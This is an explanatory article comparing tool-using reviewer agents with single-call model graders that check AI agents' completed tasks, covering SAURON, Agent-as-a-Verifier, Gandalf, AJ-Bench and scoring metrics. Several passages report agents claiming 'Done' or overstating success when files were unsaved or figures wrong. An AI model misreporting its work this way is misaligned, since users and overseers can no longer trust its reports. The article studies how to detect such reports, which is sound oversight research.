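# Tool-using reviewer agents and single-call model graders for checking the results of AI-run plans

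## What are the two kinds of reviewer, and what do they look at?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Once it stops, someone has to check whether the job is done, and developers often give that check to another model. They use the verdicts to compute benchmark scores and as rewards when training new agents, so a reviewer that accepts false reports of success can teach agents to produce them. The reviewer can be a single-call grader, which receives fixed material once and returns a score or verdict, or a reviewer agent, which takes several steps to open files, run code or query the environment before it decides.

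Suppose a user asks an agent to update the sales figures in a spreadsheet. The agent opens the workbook, types the new numbers into the right cells and replies "done", but never saves the file, so the copy on disk still holds the old numbers. *HybridCUA* (2026), a paper on agents that combine mouse clicks with typed commands, includes a warning in its instructions for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc that only the saved file carries the state of the document. A reviewer that opens the file can find the old numbers and fail the work, whereas a grader that reads only the reply has no evidence of the error.

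### What an agent leaves behind

A finished run leaves an answer, a trace and a final state. The answer is the agent's closing message to the user. The trace is the record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The final state is what exists in the environment at the end, such as files, database records and open windows. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight booking to show how the answer can differ from the final state. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the final state is whether the database contains a reservation.

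A reviewer may check any of the three, and where it should look depends on the requirement. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, work through a case in which a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent's whole reply is "Done—report updated", and behind it lie 51 recorded events. The grading rubric has 30 criteria, each a single checkable requirement that the run either meets or does not:

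- The stored savings goal must be $20,000. One look at the final state settles this.
- The agent must have consulted the Chase bank account before it reported a total. Only the trace can settle that.
- The Amazon total in the saved report must match the account data. This takes both sources: the report gives $1,147, while the lookup in the trace had returned $1,832.48.

An outcome criterion is a requirement on the result, and a process criterion is a requirement on how the agent reached it. In their main test of 100 personal-assistant runs, Sanayei and colleagues classed 411 of 2,586 criteria as process criteria. Many of the actions covered by these criteria cannot be seen in the final state.

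### Single-call graders

The literature's usual name for the single-call grader is "LLM-as-a-judge", LLM being short for large language model. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define it with one formula:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the work under review, $C$ is the context that the grader receives with it, such as a rubric, a reference answer or part of a trace, $J$ is the model, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The definition still applies if the model reasons at length before it answers. The grader has no evidence beyond $x$ and $C$, and can otherwise draw only on what it learned in training.

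*When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes three forms the verdict can take. In pointwise grading, the model scores one item at a time. In pairwise grading, it compares two items and picks the better one. In checklist grading, it works through specific criteria. Pairwise grading suits ranking chatbots but is a poor fit for checking finished work, since a grader can correctly prefer one of two workbooks even when neither agent saved its changes. Checklist grading fits better, though the result depends on how the developer combines the criteria. Anthropic describes some schemes in which a weighted score has to reach a threshold and others in which every check has to pass. A run that meets 29 of 30 criteria would score 97% on a plain average but fail if every check had to pass.

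### What goes into the evidence packet

A single-call grader receives a fixed set of material, called its evidence packet. Someone must choose the contents in advance, and any choice leaves something out.

The least a grader can be given is the agent's answer alone. Sanayei and colleagues tested a grader called Autorubric this way. The answer is enough when the criterion concerns the answer itself, such as whether a message mentions a deadline. For other criteria, the grader has to trust the agent's account, and agents sometimes overstate their success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success. In one of these cases, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request the user cared about tracked a different branch, in a contributor's own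 copy of the repository. A report like this is hard to fault from the text because the agent did pass the tests and push a branch.

Adding the full trace lets the grader see which tools the agent called, in what order, and what they returned, so it can check that the Chase lookup preceded the report. It still cannot see anything that the agent's tools never displayed. If a write command returns no error but leaves the file unchanged, which Sanayei and colleagues call a silent write failure, the trace may look like a success. The trace's length is also a problem because, according to earlier findings they cite, models become less accurate as their input grows, and even less accurate when the relevant passage is near the middle. The trace also mixes observations with the agent's commentary on them, so the grader has to keep the two apart.

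A before-and-after snapshot leaves out the commentary. The developer copies the files or database before the agent starts and again when it finishes, and the grader judges the differences. Archipelago, another system in the comparison by Sanayei and colleagues, works this way. The unsaved spreadsheet is easy to spot because the two copies of the file are identical. Snapshots also expose changes that nobody requested. On the easy tasks in *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a benchmark of edits to office documents, OpenAI's Codex passed all 50 checks on the requested edits, but eight of its workbooks failed a stricter test. Comparing the input and output files showed that each failed because a hidden worksheet had become visible. (According to the paper, this does not by itself make a workbook unusable.) A snapshot doesn't show how the agent reached its result, so a correct total looks the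 same whether the agent took it from the right account or guessed it.

The last common packet consists of fixed images, either screenshots of a desktop or renders of a document or scene. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reprints the prompt of one such grader, which receives the user's goal, a list of the agent's actions with its reasoning, and a screenshot of the last step. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) shows that many different program states can produce the same picture on the screen, so no model can in general recover the state from the picture, however good its vision. A cell that displays 1,240 may hold a formula or a typed number, and rows may be hidden or off the screen. When a task depends on such content, a screenshot isn't enough to determine whether it succeeded.

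When the task is to edit an image or fix a slide's layout, the reviewer has to judge the rendered picture, and Yang and colleagues accept that reading the underlying data gives no advantage there. *StructAgent* (2026) documents cases where queries to files and applications recovered evidence that screenshots missed, and others where screenshots revealed that a query had matched out-of-date data.

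A grader given several kinds of evidence in one packet may not weigh them sensibly. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of image-reading graders on runs from four platforms and found that their dominant failure was accepting incomplete tasks as successes. Their verdicts depended more on the agent's written history than on the screen.

### Reviewer agents

A reviewer agent does not depend on a packet that someone assembled before knowing what would matter. You and colleagues describe its work as a loop:

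$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid k_t), \qquad o_t = \Omega(a_t), \qquad k_{t+1} = u(k_t, a_t, o_t)$$

At the start, $k_0$ holds the work under review and any initial context. The policy $\pi$ selects an action $a_t$, such as opening a file. The action returns an observation $o_t$, and the update $u$ adds it to what the reviewer knows. At step $T$ the reviewer stops, and a function $g$ turns the accumulated findings into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(k_T)$.

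In the spreadsheet case, $k_0$ contains the user's request and the word "done". The reviewer might first list the folder and see that the workbook's timestamp is older than the agent's run. That is suspicious but not conclusive, since the agent could have saved a copy elsewhere. So the reviewer searches for other recent workbooks, finds none, opens the original, reads the old figures and returns a fail. The reviewer chose its second action based on its first observation, which a single-call grader cannot do.

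*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reviewers of this kind, includes the log of a real example. A user had asked an agent to collect every date in 2024 from a set of files into a new file called timeline.txt, and the agent had finished with the words "Task completed". The reviewer listed the directory, found the file and read it. Then it opened only three of the source files to check whether the dates in the timeline occurred there. Because a reviewer agent chooses what to inspect, it can miss a mistake by never looking at it.

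A reviewer can miss a failure if it checks the wrong place. Yang and colleagues describe a calendar task in which the Downloads folder held a complete copy of the events, but the calendar itself contained only 8 of the 14. Their reviewer caught the shortfall because it queried the calendar's own data store.

You et al. point out that a grader may also lack facts from outside the environment, such as the current prescribing information needed to check a dosage in a medical report. A reviewer can look these up with a search engine or a document store. An inspection tool is anything a reviewer can call to obtain a new observation, including a web search, a shell, a renderer or a measuring script.

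### Designs in between

Many systems fall between a single-call grader and an agent that investigates freely. One way to classify them is by who decides which observations to make, and when.

The developer of a scripted test decides what to check and what counts as finished. *OpenComputer* (2026) runs a set of checking commands on the final state of each task and awards the fraction that pass, $R = N_{\text{pass}} / N_{\text{total}}$, with no model involved in the verdict. Such tests give exact results, but only for what the developer thought to check. *ComponentBench* (2026) checks the committed end state, and some of its tasks count as successes only after an explicit Save, Apply or OK. OpenComputer's test software instead tries to save open work before it runs the checks. The agent with the unsaved spreadsheet would fail under the rule that requires an explicit Save, but might well pass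 under OpenComputer's procedure.

The next type is a fixed pipeline with a model at the end. It may always retrieve the same kind of document, or always run the same test suite, and then have a model judge the work using the output. The model has real observations to use, but it cannot follow up on them. You et al. count this as Agent-as-a-Judge if the results feed into the verdict. They distinguish three degrees of control: a prescribed sequence of checks, a plan that the system fits to the case before it starts, and a procedure that changes in response to the results of the checks. The spreadsheet reviewer above belongs to the last group.

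Panels of judges are harder to classify. In the simplest version, several models or "personas" score the same work independently, and the system takes a vote or an average. You et al. exclude this version from their definition, and the formula shows why. If five graders each compute $J_i(x, C)$ and a majority decides, the outcome still depends only on $x$ and $C$. Voting can smooth out random variation between calls, but it cannot supply a file missing from the packet. None of the five graders can detect the unsaved workbook, yet their agreement may look like confirmation. The same is true of asking one model the same question ten times.

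A panel falls within the survey's definition when its members check different things, or when one member revises its judgment after reading another's critique. Debate can expose bad reasoning about the evidence in hand, but if no participant has tools, they can't gather new evidence about the final state. For checking the results of a plan, it is more useful to define a reviewer agent narrowly, as a model that works over several steps, chooses what to inspect and uses tools to inspect it.

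### A short history

Language models became common judges of other models' text in 2023, with systems such as G-Eval and MT-Bench. Yu reports that on benchmarks of this type GPT-4's judgments often correlated with aggregate human preferences at 0.8 to 0.9, which made a cheap substitute for human raters look credible. The work under review was mostly text, so a fixed packet could hold all of it. Panels and debates followed, such as ChatEval, in which several model personas discussed a response before rating it. In 2024 Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues named the agentic version in *Agent-as-a-Judge* and applied it to agents that write code, using 55 development tasks with 365 requirements. They reported that it agreed with human graders much more closely than a single-call grader did. Some earlier judging systems had already called calculators and other outside services. In the 34 tool-using judges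 that You and colleagues coded by hand, code execution and web search now account for half of the tool uses. Benchmarks for the reviewers themselves came later, including AJ-Bench in 2026, which covers 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs in web search, data systems and desktop software.

### How to measure a reviewer

To measure a reviewer, researchers need runs whose true status they already know, usually from human labels. Imagine 100 runs, half of them faulty, and a reviewer that flags some and passes the rest. These counts are invented:

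| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct runs | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that it wrongly flags: 5 of 50, or 10%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 40 of 45, or 89%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

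$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 0.89 \times 0.80}{0.89 + 0.80} \approx 0.84$$

This calculation treats a fault as the "positive" class, meaning the thing the reviewer is trying to find. Some benchmarks treat success as positive instead, so precision is the share of passes that are right and recall is the share of correct runs that the reviewer passes. The same table then gives an F1 of 0.86. The difference is small here but very large for a grader that passes everything. With success as the positive class, half of that grader's passes are right, so $P = 0.5$, and it passes every correct run, so $R = 1$. Its F1 is $2 \times 0.5 \times 1 / 1.5$, or 0.67, although it never catches a mistake. With faults as the positive class, its recall and F1 are both zero.

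AJ-Bench labels success as 1 and reports F1 on that basis, so a strict grader can score lower than one that passes every run without checking. On its slide-editing tasks, where the published rates imply an even split between successes and failures, the model GPT-5-mini scored 0.45 without tools. It caught 86% of the failed runs, but its score was low because it also rejected two thirds of the successful ones. A grader that passed every run would have scored 0.67. Labeling success as 1 also means that AJ-Bench's false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the grader passed, rather than the share of successful runs that it rejected.

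Sanayei and colleagues treat unmet criteria as the positive class. About 30% of the criteria in their main test are unmet, so a grader that marked everything as met would have an F1 of zero, and one that marked everything as unmet would have an F1 of about 0.46. Their F1 scores are therefore not on the same scale as AJ-Bench's. For a test that pairs each run containing a planted mistake with an unaltered version, they use a simpler measure, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The reviewer in the table would score 0.70 on this measure, and a grader that passed everything or flagged everything would score zero.

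## How does a tool-using reviewer reach a verdict?

A reviewer agent can open the right file and still reach the wrong verdict because it misreads a number, accepts a claim from the agent under review without checking it, or checks two figures and concludes that all ten are right. Sanayei and colleagues, of Scale AI and the University of Arizona, designed a reviewer called SAURON to prevent such mistakes. SAURON records each finding with its source, and a separate component checks the finding against that source before it can support a verdict. On their main test, SAURON scored higher than four other reviewers.

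### How SAURON gathers and checks evidence

SAURON starts with the user's request, the agent's closing message, the trace, the final state and a rubric. A small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, first sorts the criteria into groups that probably need the same evidence, with at most 12 criteria in a group by default. An ordinary program then deletes any criteria that aren't in the rubric, splits groups that are too large and gives each criterion the model left out its own group. The small model also writes a briefing of five to ten lines on the task and what the agent did, with a list of places worth inspecting. The briefing can guide the search, but it doesn't count as evidence.

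Each group of criteria goes to its own investigator, a model that works over many turns, and the investigators run in parallel. An investigator's context contains the request, its assigned criteria, the briefing, an excerpt of the closing message and a few facts about the run, such as the length of the trace. The investigator reads the trace and the final state, which stay outside its context, through queries that return limited results. It uses broad queries to find candidates, such as a search of the trace, which returns up to 20 matches by default. It then uses targeted queries to read a single event, a stored value or part of a file. By default, a query returns at most 6,000 characters of an event, and a spreadsheet preview shows 15 rows by 12 columns, but the investigator can ask for more. It can also run Python on a scratch copy of the files, for example to look for error cells in every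 sheet of a workbook.

When the investigator finds something, it submits an "evidence atom":

$$a = (x, t, \ell)$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $t$ is one of 12 evidence types and $\ell$ is the location of the source. The type determines what the investigator has to cite. For a claim about the order of two events, the investigator must cite exactly two different events in the trace. For a claim that the trace and the final state disagree, it must cite both the trace and the final state.

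The evidence verifier then fetches the cited content itself. If it finds nothing at the cited location, it rejects the atom. If a program can test the claim, it does so by comparing a stored value with the claimed one or by comparing the positions of two events. Claims that need interpretation, such as the claim that a report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases, go to a separate model call, the faithfulness checker. It sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning cannot sway it. A rejected atom returns to the investigator with an explanation, and the investigator can reword the claim or keep looking.

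SAURON applies a strict standard to claims that something did not happen. A search with no matches doesn't prove that the agent never took an action, since the search may have covered only part of the material. To show that the agent never called a particular tool, the verifier checks every recorded call. Even that doesn't rule out the broader behavior, because the agent may have done the same thing another way.

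Once it has enough evidence, the investigator proposes a verdict and cites the verified atoms that support it. A "finalizer" accepts the verdict only if it cites at least one verified atom and the cited atoms support it. If a criterion contains a word like "all" or "every", SAURON can mark it as met only when the evidence covers the whole set. In groups of eight or more criteria, another model call checks this coverage. Each verdict comes with a receipt that lists its atoms and their locations, so a person can retrace it.

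The verifier tests only whether a claim matches the source the investigator chose. If a user had two savings goals and the investigator read the wrong one, the claim "the stored goal is $20,000" could match its source and still be the wrong evidence. The finalizer checks that atoms are relevant, but it may have no information about the second goal.

### The house-fund example

In the house-fund case, the agent's whole reply was "Done—report updated". A single SAURON investigator handles the three sample criteria in one session.

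One criterion requires the stored goal to be $20,000. A grader that saw only the reply couldn't check this, since the reply doesn't mention a goal. The investigator finds the entry with a broad query and reads its value with a targeted one. It then submits the claim that the goal is $20,000, with the type "state value match" and the location budget.house_fund.goal. A program confirms that the claim matches the stored value, so the criterion is met.

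Another criterion requires the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data that the agent retrieved. The reply contains neither number. A grader that also had the report would see a plausible total of $1,147 but would have nothing to compare it with. The investigator reads the report, then finds in the trace that the account lookup returned $1,832.48. The report's total is $685.48 too low, so the criterion is unmet.

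The third criterion requires the agent to have consulted the Chase account before reporting the total. The reply doesn't mention Chase, and only the trace records the lookup. The investigator already found that lookup while checking the Amazon total, so it only has to find where the agent reported the total in the trace and compare the two positions. The lookup came first, so the criterion is met.

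A grader that saw only the word "Done" would have to guess whether each of the three criteria was met. Passing them all on trust would miss the wrong total, while failing them all for lack of proof would wrongly reject the two that the agent met. The example also shows why each criterion needs its own verdict, even when criteria share evidence. The agent consulted the right account at the right time but still saved the wrong figure.

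### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal procedure, developed at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research. Six model roles propose, run and review the checks, and an ordinary program computes the verdict from the results, so no model can award a pass directly. The procedure is mainly used to choose the best of several attempts at the same task. It can also check an agent's claims while the agent is still working, which raised the number of completed tasks on three benchmarks.

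The procedure has five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** The system turns every recorded tool call into a claim and attaches a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data, which ties the claim to the record rather than to the agent's summary. A model adds the agent's own assertions and a final claim about the delivered result. It does this before any check runs, so the results can't influence the choice of claims.
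2. **Write the acceptance conditions.** Another model lists what the finished work must satisfy. It sees the task and some information about the starting state, but not the agent's answer, the trace or the delivered files. An agent might describe its goal as "the provided tests pass" when the user asked for more, and a model that had read this account might adopt the easier goal.
3. **Challenge the conditions.** A critic tries to imagine a case in which every condition holds but the task is not done, or one in which the task is done but a condition fails. For the spreadsheet task, "the workbook opens" would be too weak, since the old figures would pass. "The agent typed the figures by hand" would be too strict, since a script could do the job equally well. If an objection still stands after four rounds, the claim stays unverified.
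4. **Run the checks.** For each condition, one model proposes a method, another carries it out and a third reviews the evidence. The reviewing model can order up to three repeats.
5. **Combine the results.** The program applies fixed rules to the reviewed evidence and returns a verdict.

Each condition has a label for how binding it is ("must" or "should") and another for the kind of evidence that can settle it. "Record" evidence comes from the tool calls in the trace, while "world" evidence comes from the delivered state. A check can end in four ways: the condition holds, the check refutes it, the check is unavailable in the captured environment, or the check fails to finish. The result counts only if

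$$b \succeq \beta \quad \text{and} \quad (z = \text{refuted} \Rightarrow \ell = \text{conclusive}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the kind of evidence the condition requires, $b$ is the kind the check produced, $z$ is the outcome, and $\ell$ is the strength of the evidence. World evidence ranks above record evidence. The second part of the rule protects correct work from weak objections. A reviewer that reads code and suspects a bug cannot refute the result until it has a conclusive demonstration.

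The table gives the main rules for the final verdict, with invented examples based on the agent that updated the sales figures.

| Verdict | Main rule | Spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every condition holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered state | The saved workbook contains the new figures |
| Supported | Every condition holds, but some of the evidence is limited | The figures are right, but the reviewer could only read a requested macro's code, not run it |
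| Partial | Every check that ran succeeded, but the reviewer could not run at least one | The figures are right, but the user also wanted a copy on a server that the reviewer can't reach |
| Unverified | A check or its review failed, or all the evidence comes from the record | The checking script crashes before it reads the file |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a "must" condition is false | The saved workbook still contains the old figures |

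Breaking a "should" condition caps the verdict at partial but doesn't refute the work. A flaw in the agent's reasoning doesn't refute the work either. An intermediate claim is only as strong as the weakest claim it depends on, but the final claim has its own acceptance conditions, so an agent can explain its work badly and still pass if the result meets them.

### Why the record cannot settle the delivered state

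In the spreadsheet case, the trace accurately records the commands that entered the new numbers, but the file on disk is still out of date. A trace holds what the agent's tools returned when they ran, so it can also miss later changes. The agent determined which observations the trace would contain by choosing which commands to run.

Sun and colleagues do not let evidence from the run's record satisfy or refute a condition on the delivered state. An error message halfway through a run doesn't prove the final file is wrong, because the agent may have fixed the problem later. If the record is the only evidence for a result, the system returns "unverified" even when every check succeeded.

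Models still write the conditions and decide what would settle them, and this can defeat the rule. In one task, an agent had to rank documents by their similarity to a query and save the fifth, but it got the ranking wrong. When GPT-5.6 Luna filled the six roles, it wrote a sensible condition, that the saved document was the fifth most similar, but accepted the agent's own recorded ranking as proof, so the verdict was "verified". With the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, the decisive conditions covered only the contents of the record and the file. These conditions held, but another check was unavailable, so the verdict was "partial".

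Sun and colleagues count this as an improvement because an abstention replaced a false pass. But Terra didn't find the mistake, and under the system's rules the run might well have passed if the missing check had succeeded. To catch the error, the reviewer would have had to recompute the ranking or get it from a source other than the agent.

A reviewer can't judge a process criterion, such as the Chase lookup, from the delivered state. Similarly, Che, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameLogicBench* that a video game can break its own rules while it runs and still end in a valid state. Their scripted tests check the rules at every update of the simulation. Agent-as-a-Verifier allows for such criteria by letting the reviewer use the record to settle conditions about the run itself.

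### Gandalf and the 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler design called Gandalf. A single agent with a terminal and a file editor reads the criteria, decides what to inspect and returns a verdict on each criterion with its reasons. No separate component checks those reasons against the files. When Sanayei and colleagues switched off claim checking in SAURON, its F1 fell by 0.03, so a design without this step may not lose much.

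Dücker and colleagues based Gandalf on a study of rubrics for investment-banking tasks. They identified nine kinds of check a reviewer must perform, such as recomputing a figure from its inputs or tracing a value from one sheet to another. In all nine, the right files and order of steps varied from one criterion to the next, so they left these choices to the reviewer. Six of the nine depend on details that are lost when a program converts a file to text or an image, such as formulas, layout data and links between files. Gandalf therefore works in the same environment as the agent it reviews, with the same software, and opens the files in their original formats. Two kinds of check need knowledge that the criterion leaves out, such as accounting rules on plus and minus signs, which the developer can supply in one guide for the whole set of tasks.

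A reviewer that works in the agent's environment could change what it is grading. For example, if it found the unsaved workbook still open and saved it, a failed run would become a successful one. Gandalf starts only after the agent has finished, works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and has no tools that can alter the original.

The 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge gave its reviewer less freedom. Zhuge and colleagues first built eight modules:

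- **Graph** maps the project's files and their dependencies.
- **Locate** finds the file that a requirement refers to.
- **Read** opens files in 33 formats.
- **Search** looks for relevant pieces of code.
- **Retrieve** pulls passages from the trace.
- **Ask** decides whether the work meets the requirement.
- **Memory** stores earlier judgments.
- **Planning** chooses the next action.

The best version dropped search, memory and planning. Planning proved unstable, so the steps follow a fixed workflow instead. The projects were too small for search to matter, and memory did harm because one wrong judgment could lead to others. SAURON's investigators also reuse earlier work, but they share checked observations rather than verdicts. A mistaken verdict on one criterion therefore can't directly affect the next, although a faulty observation could still affect several.

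Zhuge and colleagues also added the remaining modules one at a time to a reviewer judging the work of OpenHands, a coding agent. With "ask" alone, the reviewer agreed with the human consensus on 65% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76% after they added the project map, 82% after file reading and 90% after the module that finds the right file. Retrieving passages from the trace added nothing here, though it did help with two other coding agents. The gains depend partly on the order in which modules are added because, for example, finding a file does little for a reviewer that can't read it.

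### Choosing the next check

You et al. distinguish four ways for a reviewer to choose among its tools. It can follow a fixed rule that matches each type of question to a tool, so a calculation might always go to a code interpreter. It can also answer from the evidence it already has and call a tool only when that evidence seems insufficient. More flexible reviewers, such as SAURON and Gandalf, use each result to choose the next query. The most active reviewers create new evidence by running their own tests. For example, Agent-as-a-Verifier tested a matrix calculation program on 4,083 inputs before it found one that the program got wrong.

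The range of checks a reviewer can run also matters. Gandalf's terminal can run almost any check that the environment allows, including ones its developers never thought of. SAURON's queries are narrower, but every result has an address that the evidence verifier can revisit. SAURON's Python tool can also run a wide range of checks, and SAURON stores the code and output of each run under an identifier that a claim can cite.

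Agent-as-a-Verifier ranks its methods by strength. The strongest settles the condition exactly as written. Next is a sound test of a narrower condition, with a list of the assumptions needed to extend the result to the original, and then a disciplined reading of the code. The system may use a weaker method only after it has recorded why every stronger one is unavailable. The reviewing model has to agree, which stops the system from reading code just because running it would take longer.

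An agent can also investigate before the work exists. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), an agent explores a code repository and a description of the requested change, then writes a rubric that a grader later applies to proposed changes without running them. The rubric can reflect details of the project that a generic one would miss, but the agent explores too early to find out whether a particular change works.

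When a reviewer chooses its own checks, two reviews of the same work may disagree because they checked different things. Che and colleagues avoid this by scoring without models, so replaying the same test always gives the same verdict. Agent-as-a-Verifier saves the evidence for each check so that someone else can rerun it, but a second review might still choose different checks.

### When to stop, and what to do with an open question

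| Reviewer | Stops when | If the evidence does not decide the question |
|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Every criterion has a verdict, or the budget runs out | Marks the criterion unmet and flags the missing evidence |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Every condition has a reviewed result, or the retries run out | Returns "partial" or "unverified" |
| Gandalf | The agent finishes, gets stuck, takes 500 steps or runs out of time | Must still choose met or unmet; retries any criterion without a verdict |
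| 2024 Agent-as-a-Judge | The fixed workflow ends | Must still choose met or unmet |

SAURON's budget depends on the number of criteria in the group. With $n$ criteria and default settings, the investigator gets $20 + 7.5n$ turns, up to a maximum of 60. A group of three gets 42 turns, along with 50 trace searches, 700,000 tokens and 25 minutes. That is 14 turns per criterion, compared with only five in a full group of 12. Large groups therefore work well only if their criteria share evidence. The investigator is also told to decide as soon as the evidence allows, because each extra turn costs money. If the budget runs out, the investigator has one last turn to reach verdicts from the evidence already verified.

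Other systems stop when there are signs that more work would not change the answer. You et al. describe panels that stop when their members agree or when another round leaves the result unchanged, and single reviewers that stop when the evidence seems sufficient. They caution that none of these signs shows that a reviewer's confidence matches its accuracy. A reviewer can stop too early, especially if all the evidence it has found points one way.

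How a reviewer should treat open questions depends on how the verdict will be used. SAURON's instructions include the rule "There is no abstention", and a criterion that it can't verify counts as unmet. This is cautious for training, since an agent gets no reward for claims that nobody can confirm. However, some correct work fails because the evidence was missing or the budget was too small. The flag at least lets people separate these cases from proven failures.

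Abstaining makes more sense when the system is choosing among several attempts. Agent-as-a-Verifier ranks an unverified attempt below a partial one but above a refuted one, so a crashed check doesn't count as proof of failure. If every attempt is unverified, though, the system can't use the verdicts to choose among them.

### Keeping the agent's account at a distance

A reviewer can't completely ignore the agent's account, because it may contain claims to check, such as having emailed a report, and because some criteria concern the wording of the message. SAURON shows its investigators an excerpt of the closing message and lets them use it to judge criteria about the text. For criteria about what the agent did or what should exist in the environment, the instructions require evidence from the trace or the final state. Gandalf also includes the closing message in its prompt.

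Telling a model to distrust a text protects it less than never showing it the text. Agent-as-a-Verifier therefore withholds the agent's account from the model that writes the acceptance conditions, where a favorable description of the goal could do the most damage. SAURON's faithfulness checker may well read something the agent wrote, if that is the cited source, but it is protected in a different way because it does not see the investigator's interpretation.

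Hiding the agent's account doesn't remove the agent's influence, because the agent also made the files the reviewer inspects. In a database-recovery task, Sun and colleagues found that their system marked a faulty result as verified with either of the two models. It had checked the recovered contents against the database the agent had repaired.

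## Does the same model catch more mistakes when it has tools?

Giving a model tools usually raises its score as a reviewer, but the higher score doesn't always mean it catches more mistakes. On AJ-Bench, where researchers ran the same models with and without tools, one of the two main models improved mostly because it rejected correct work less often. The models without tools also saw less evidence, so most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of tools and extra information.

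### The 2024 result

Zhuge and colleagues made an early comparison using DevAI, their set of 55 tasks that each involve building a small AI program. Three coding agents, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task. Three human experts judged whether each agent had met the tasks' 365 requirements. The experts spent about 58 hours working separately and another 28.5 hours debating their differences until they agreed. The table shows how often each reviewer matched this consensus.

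| Reviewer | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call grader, no trace | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Single-call grader, with trace | 69% | 72% | 71% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, no trace | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, with trace | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| One human expert, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Marking every requirement unmet | 78% | 55% | 57% |

With the trace available, the agentic reviewer agreed with the consensus on about 90% of requirements, and the single-call grader on about 70%. The agentic reviewer did about as well as one expert working alone.

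The last row matters because the coding agents failed most of the requirements. By the experts' count, MetaGPT met only 22%, so a grader could have matched them 78% of the time by marking everything unmet. The single-call grader's 84% on MetaGPT is therefore less impressive than it looks, a problem Zhuge and colleagues point out. OpenHands is a better test, since it met 43% of the requirements. There, the single-call grader without the trace marked only 11% as met and agreed with the experts barely more often than if it had marked everything unmet. With the trace, it did better, but the agentic reviewer still matched the experts on 71 more of the 365 requirements. Each figure is a single result, so the variation between runs is unknown, but it is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

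### AJ-Bench: the same model with and without tools

AJ-Bench, which Shi and colleagues published in April 2026, covers more kinds of work: web search, file systems, Postgres databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, a program repeats the agent's recorded actions in a fresh environment, and the tool-using reviewer then explores the result. For search tasks, the reviewer has a web browser.

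The main comparison uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, set to low reasoning effort, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model reviewed the work three times with tools and three times without. In the table, "deep search" tasks require several linked steps to find an answer, and "wide search" tasks require collecting a broad set of facts. The last column gives the F1 score a grader would get by calling everything a success, calculated from the published error rates.

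| Area | Runs | GPT-5-mini, without → with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with tools | Always "success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Deep search | 156 | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.82 | 0.80 |
| File systems | 129 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.60 → 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Postgres | 100 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.66 → 0.73 | 0.64 |
| PowerPoint | 42 | 0.45 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.83 | 0.67 |
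| Word | 24 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Excel | 38 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Average of the areas | | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.67 |

Both models gained 0.13 on average. The gains ranged from 0.02 on Postgres to 0.31 on PowerPoint, both with GPT-5-mini.

Human annotators labeled the deep-search answers. Scripts labeled the file, database and office runs, and people then checked the results. For wide search, the label is the majority vote of six language models, so a high score there partly reflects agreement with other models.

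### What the graders without tools could see

For office tasks, the grader's prompt contained only the user's instruction and the text of the agent's action log. In one example, the user wanted an image on slide 2 moved to the right. The log lists some clicks, a drag from one screen position to another and the file names of the screenshots. A grader can work out that the agent dragged something to the right, but it can't tell whether the image moved. The reviewer with tools read the program's list of on-screen elements and found that the image had moved from position 364 to 930, which is right of the slide's center.

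Graders of file and database work saw the task and the trace. Graders of search results had to rely on knowledge from training, and the prompt required them to fail any claim they couldn't verify. Under that rule, even a careful grader will reject correct answers about obscure facts.

The instructions differed as well. For office tasks, Shi and colleagues told the reviewer with tools to focus on the main goal and accept any method that achieved it, while they told the grader without tools to look for errors and inconsistencies. Some of the drop in false alarms may therefore come from the prompts' wording.

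### More mistakes caught, or fewer false alarms?

The "always success" grader averaged 0.67, higher than either main model scored without tools. Only four of the 13 models that Shi and colleagues tested without tools beat that average. On deep search, where about two thirds of the items are correct, GPT-5-mini scored below the "always success" grader even with tools, and DeepSeek scored only slightly above it.

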